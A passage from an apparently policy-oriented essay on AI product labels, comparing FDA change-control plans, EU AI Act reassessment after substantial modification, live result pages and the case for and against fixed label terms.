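- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA (2025) has since reissued the guidance with the same basic contents.

The FDA also recommends that the device's labelling tell users that the device contains machine learning and has an approved plan, and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the manufacturer should describe what changed, summarise current performance, and explain how it will inform users, for example through a version history. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its approved plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can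 seek to have it seized.

A plan like this replaces a claim about a system's current error rate with a claim about its limits. In the worked example, the developer could promise to release an update only if errors stay at or below 2% on easy questions and 12% on hard ones. The label would then stay accurate through any number of updates. It would still give no warning to the deployer whose questions are 70% hard, because the plan covers changes to the system, not changes in who uses it. Medical devices partly avoid this problem because regulators approve them for particular patients and purposes. A general chatbot has no such limits, and its developer can hardly list in advance everything an update might affect.

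Even a well-run plan for updating one AI system can cause errors in another. Schnurr (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. In a hospital with several linked AI systems, one rates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to decide how readily to sound an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first system recalibrates it under a declared plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. This slightly changes what the ratings mean, so the alarm system may perform worse than its label states, although nobody has changed it.

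Researchers don't appear to have tested how patients or doctors understand a notice that a device may change. If such a notice works no better than the chatbot warnings did, the FDA's recommendation to report current performance after each update will help more.

### A new assessment after a substantial modification

For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the EU's AI Act instead requires a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must complete it and then attach the CE mark, the EU's general sign of compliance, before selling the system. A system that undergoes a substantial modification counts as new and needs another assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the earlier assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The European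 Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a change of operating system as an example. Whoever makes the modification becomes the provider, so a deployer can become responsible for the new assessment.

The originally adopted text on the European Commission's *Article 43* page also exempts changes the provider fixed in advance for a system that keeps learning after sale, much like the American plans. These rules don't apply yet. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission’s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the deadline is 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products.

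Schnurr shows how uncertain the threshold is with the case of a retailer that buys software for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Adding video analysis and using the software to evaluate existing staff for promotion would probably be a substantial modification. It is much less clear what happens if the retailer does only one of the following:

- It uses the software for all its vacancies, not just the entry-level ones.
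- It retrains the model on the latest 12 months of applications, which may slightly shift performance between demographic groups.
- It lowers the cut-off for the shortlist through a settings page that the vendor provides.
- It receives an upgrade in which the vendor has swapped the underlying model.

If managers' applications are harder to rank than shop assistants', a retailer that starts using the same software for managers will see a higher error rate, yet it may not have to carry out a new assessment. The provider can also reduce its future duties by defining the original assessment broadly, but a broad assessment gives buyers less information about any particular use.

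The CE mark looks the same before and after reassessment, so readers can't tell from it that anything has changed. The interviews about the Swiss certification label suggest that people wouldn't know exactly what the auditors had checked either. The duty to reassess may still protect people, because someone must test the system again.

### A live record behind the label

A label can link to a page that the provider or an outside tester keeps up to date. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues plan this for their chatbot label, and they allow experts to add, revise and retire tests as knowledge improves. A fall in a chatbot's score from 70% to 60% could therefore result from a change in the chatbot or in the tests. The page would have to keep old results beside new ones for readers to tell which.

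Test results are easier to keep up to date than the error rate in actual use. A deployer can record every question and answer, but it doesn't know which answers were wrong until someone checks them. Sometimes a modest sample is enough. If the deployer in the worked example checked 500 random answers and found 45 errors, its estimated error rate would be 9%, plus or minus about 2.5 percentage points, which is enough to show that the 4% on the label didn't apply to its customers. This works only where a checker can tell whether an answer is right, which is easier for opening hours than for legal advice.

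Deployers may not want to publish such a figure, and outsiders may be unable to produce it. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking in their terms of service, either explicitly or through bans on building competing products, which could also cover benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under a competing-products clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

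A live record also doesn't help people who never open it, and the experiments with QR codes and hidden privacy settings suggest that there are many of them. To reach these people, the important result has to be on the label itself, where it can go out of date.

### The strongest case for fixed terms

Fixed terms let people compare products and let regulators punish false claims, and variation alone is a weak reason to give that up. Food and car labels work even though fat varies from packet to packet of mince and fuel use from driver to driver, because a standard method produces the figures and people understand that they are typical rather than exact.

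The Workado case supports the argument about enforcement because the company had given a number and a scope that others could test. "Highly accurate" would have been much harder to disprove. According to the FTC, the final order allows Workado to make claims about the effectiveness of its AI detectors only if they aren't misleading and it has reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence. But Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards for such evidence are still developing. With an agreed test, companies would know in advance what they have to show.

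The comparison with food is weaker than the one with cars. Mince has the same fat content whoever eats it, whereas a driver's habits affect fuel use and a user's questions affect how well an AI system performs. But a car that uses less fuel in the official test will usually use less on the road, so the ranking helps even drivers who never match the official figure. This may be only partly true of AI systems. Hua and colleagues' rankings suggest that a fixed test can separate strong systems from weak ones but is less reliable for choosing between systems that score 4% and 5%, which is the choice many buyers face.

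Official tests also tempt companies to cheat. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. An AI company could train a model on the test questions used for its label, or send those questions to a better model. After the Volkswagen case, regulators kept emissions limits and added tests on real roads. The equivalent for AI would be to check the answers a deployer's system gives in real use.

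### The strongest case against fixed terms

The comparison with cars assumes that people can agree on what to test. A car has one main job, while someone may use a chatbot to write a poem, check a contract or ask about chest pain, and there is no typical mix of these uses. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that users change their behaviour in response to a system and find uses that nobody intended, so testing before release can't fully predict how the system will behave.

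Schnurr describes the same gap in law. A company may license a general assistant for all its staff, and HR may start using it to summarise CVs and compare candidates. Nobody has assessed the assistant for this purpose, so there is no baseline for judging a change.

Existing tests are a poor basis for official terms. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a review of 445 AI benchmarks in which only 16% had undergone any statistical testing of their properties, and about 22% lacked a definition of what they were meant to measure. Experts also disagree about definitions. One may count a chatbot's reassurance as support and another as flattery, and whoever writes a standard label has to choose between them.

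Any closed list of behaviours will leave out some that matter. Readers of app-store labels who trusted the company tended to take a missing entry as a "no". A chatbot label with entries for bias, privacy and factual errors might therefore reassure a parent that the chatbot doesn't encourage dependence, although nobody tested for it. Adding "not tested" would be more honest, but buyers may not treat it as a warning, just as some gave the smart speaker marked "not disclosed" the benefit of the doubt. A company would then gain by skipping tests it expected to do badly on. Lawmakers could require certain tests, but they would first have to choose them, and "not tested" can't cover behaviours that nobody has thought of.

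Varying behaviour is a strong objection to giving a general chatbot a single error rate, but a weak one when the system has a single job. Regulators can agree on test conditions for software that ranks applicants for shop jobs, much as they do for cars. A fixed vocabulary can also describe a general chatbot truthfully if it is limited to process claims, an exact version, and dated results on named tests.

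Many companies build narrow products on general models. A train operator's chatbot that answers only questions about tickets, for example, has a definite purpose, real customers and answers that staff can check. The model's developer can't know what passengers will ask, but the operator can look at last month's questions. If a label is to give an error rate, the operator is in a position to measure it, and would have to measure it again after each change to the model, its instructions or the fares.
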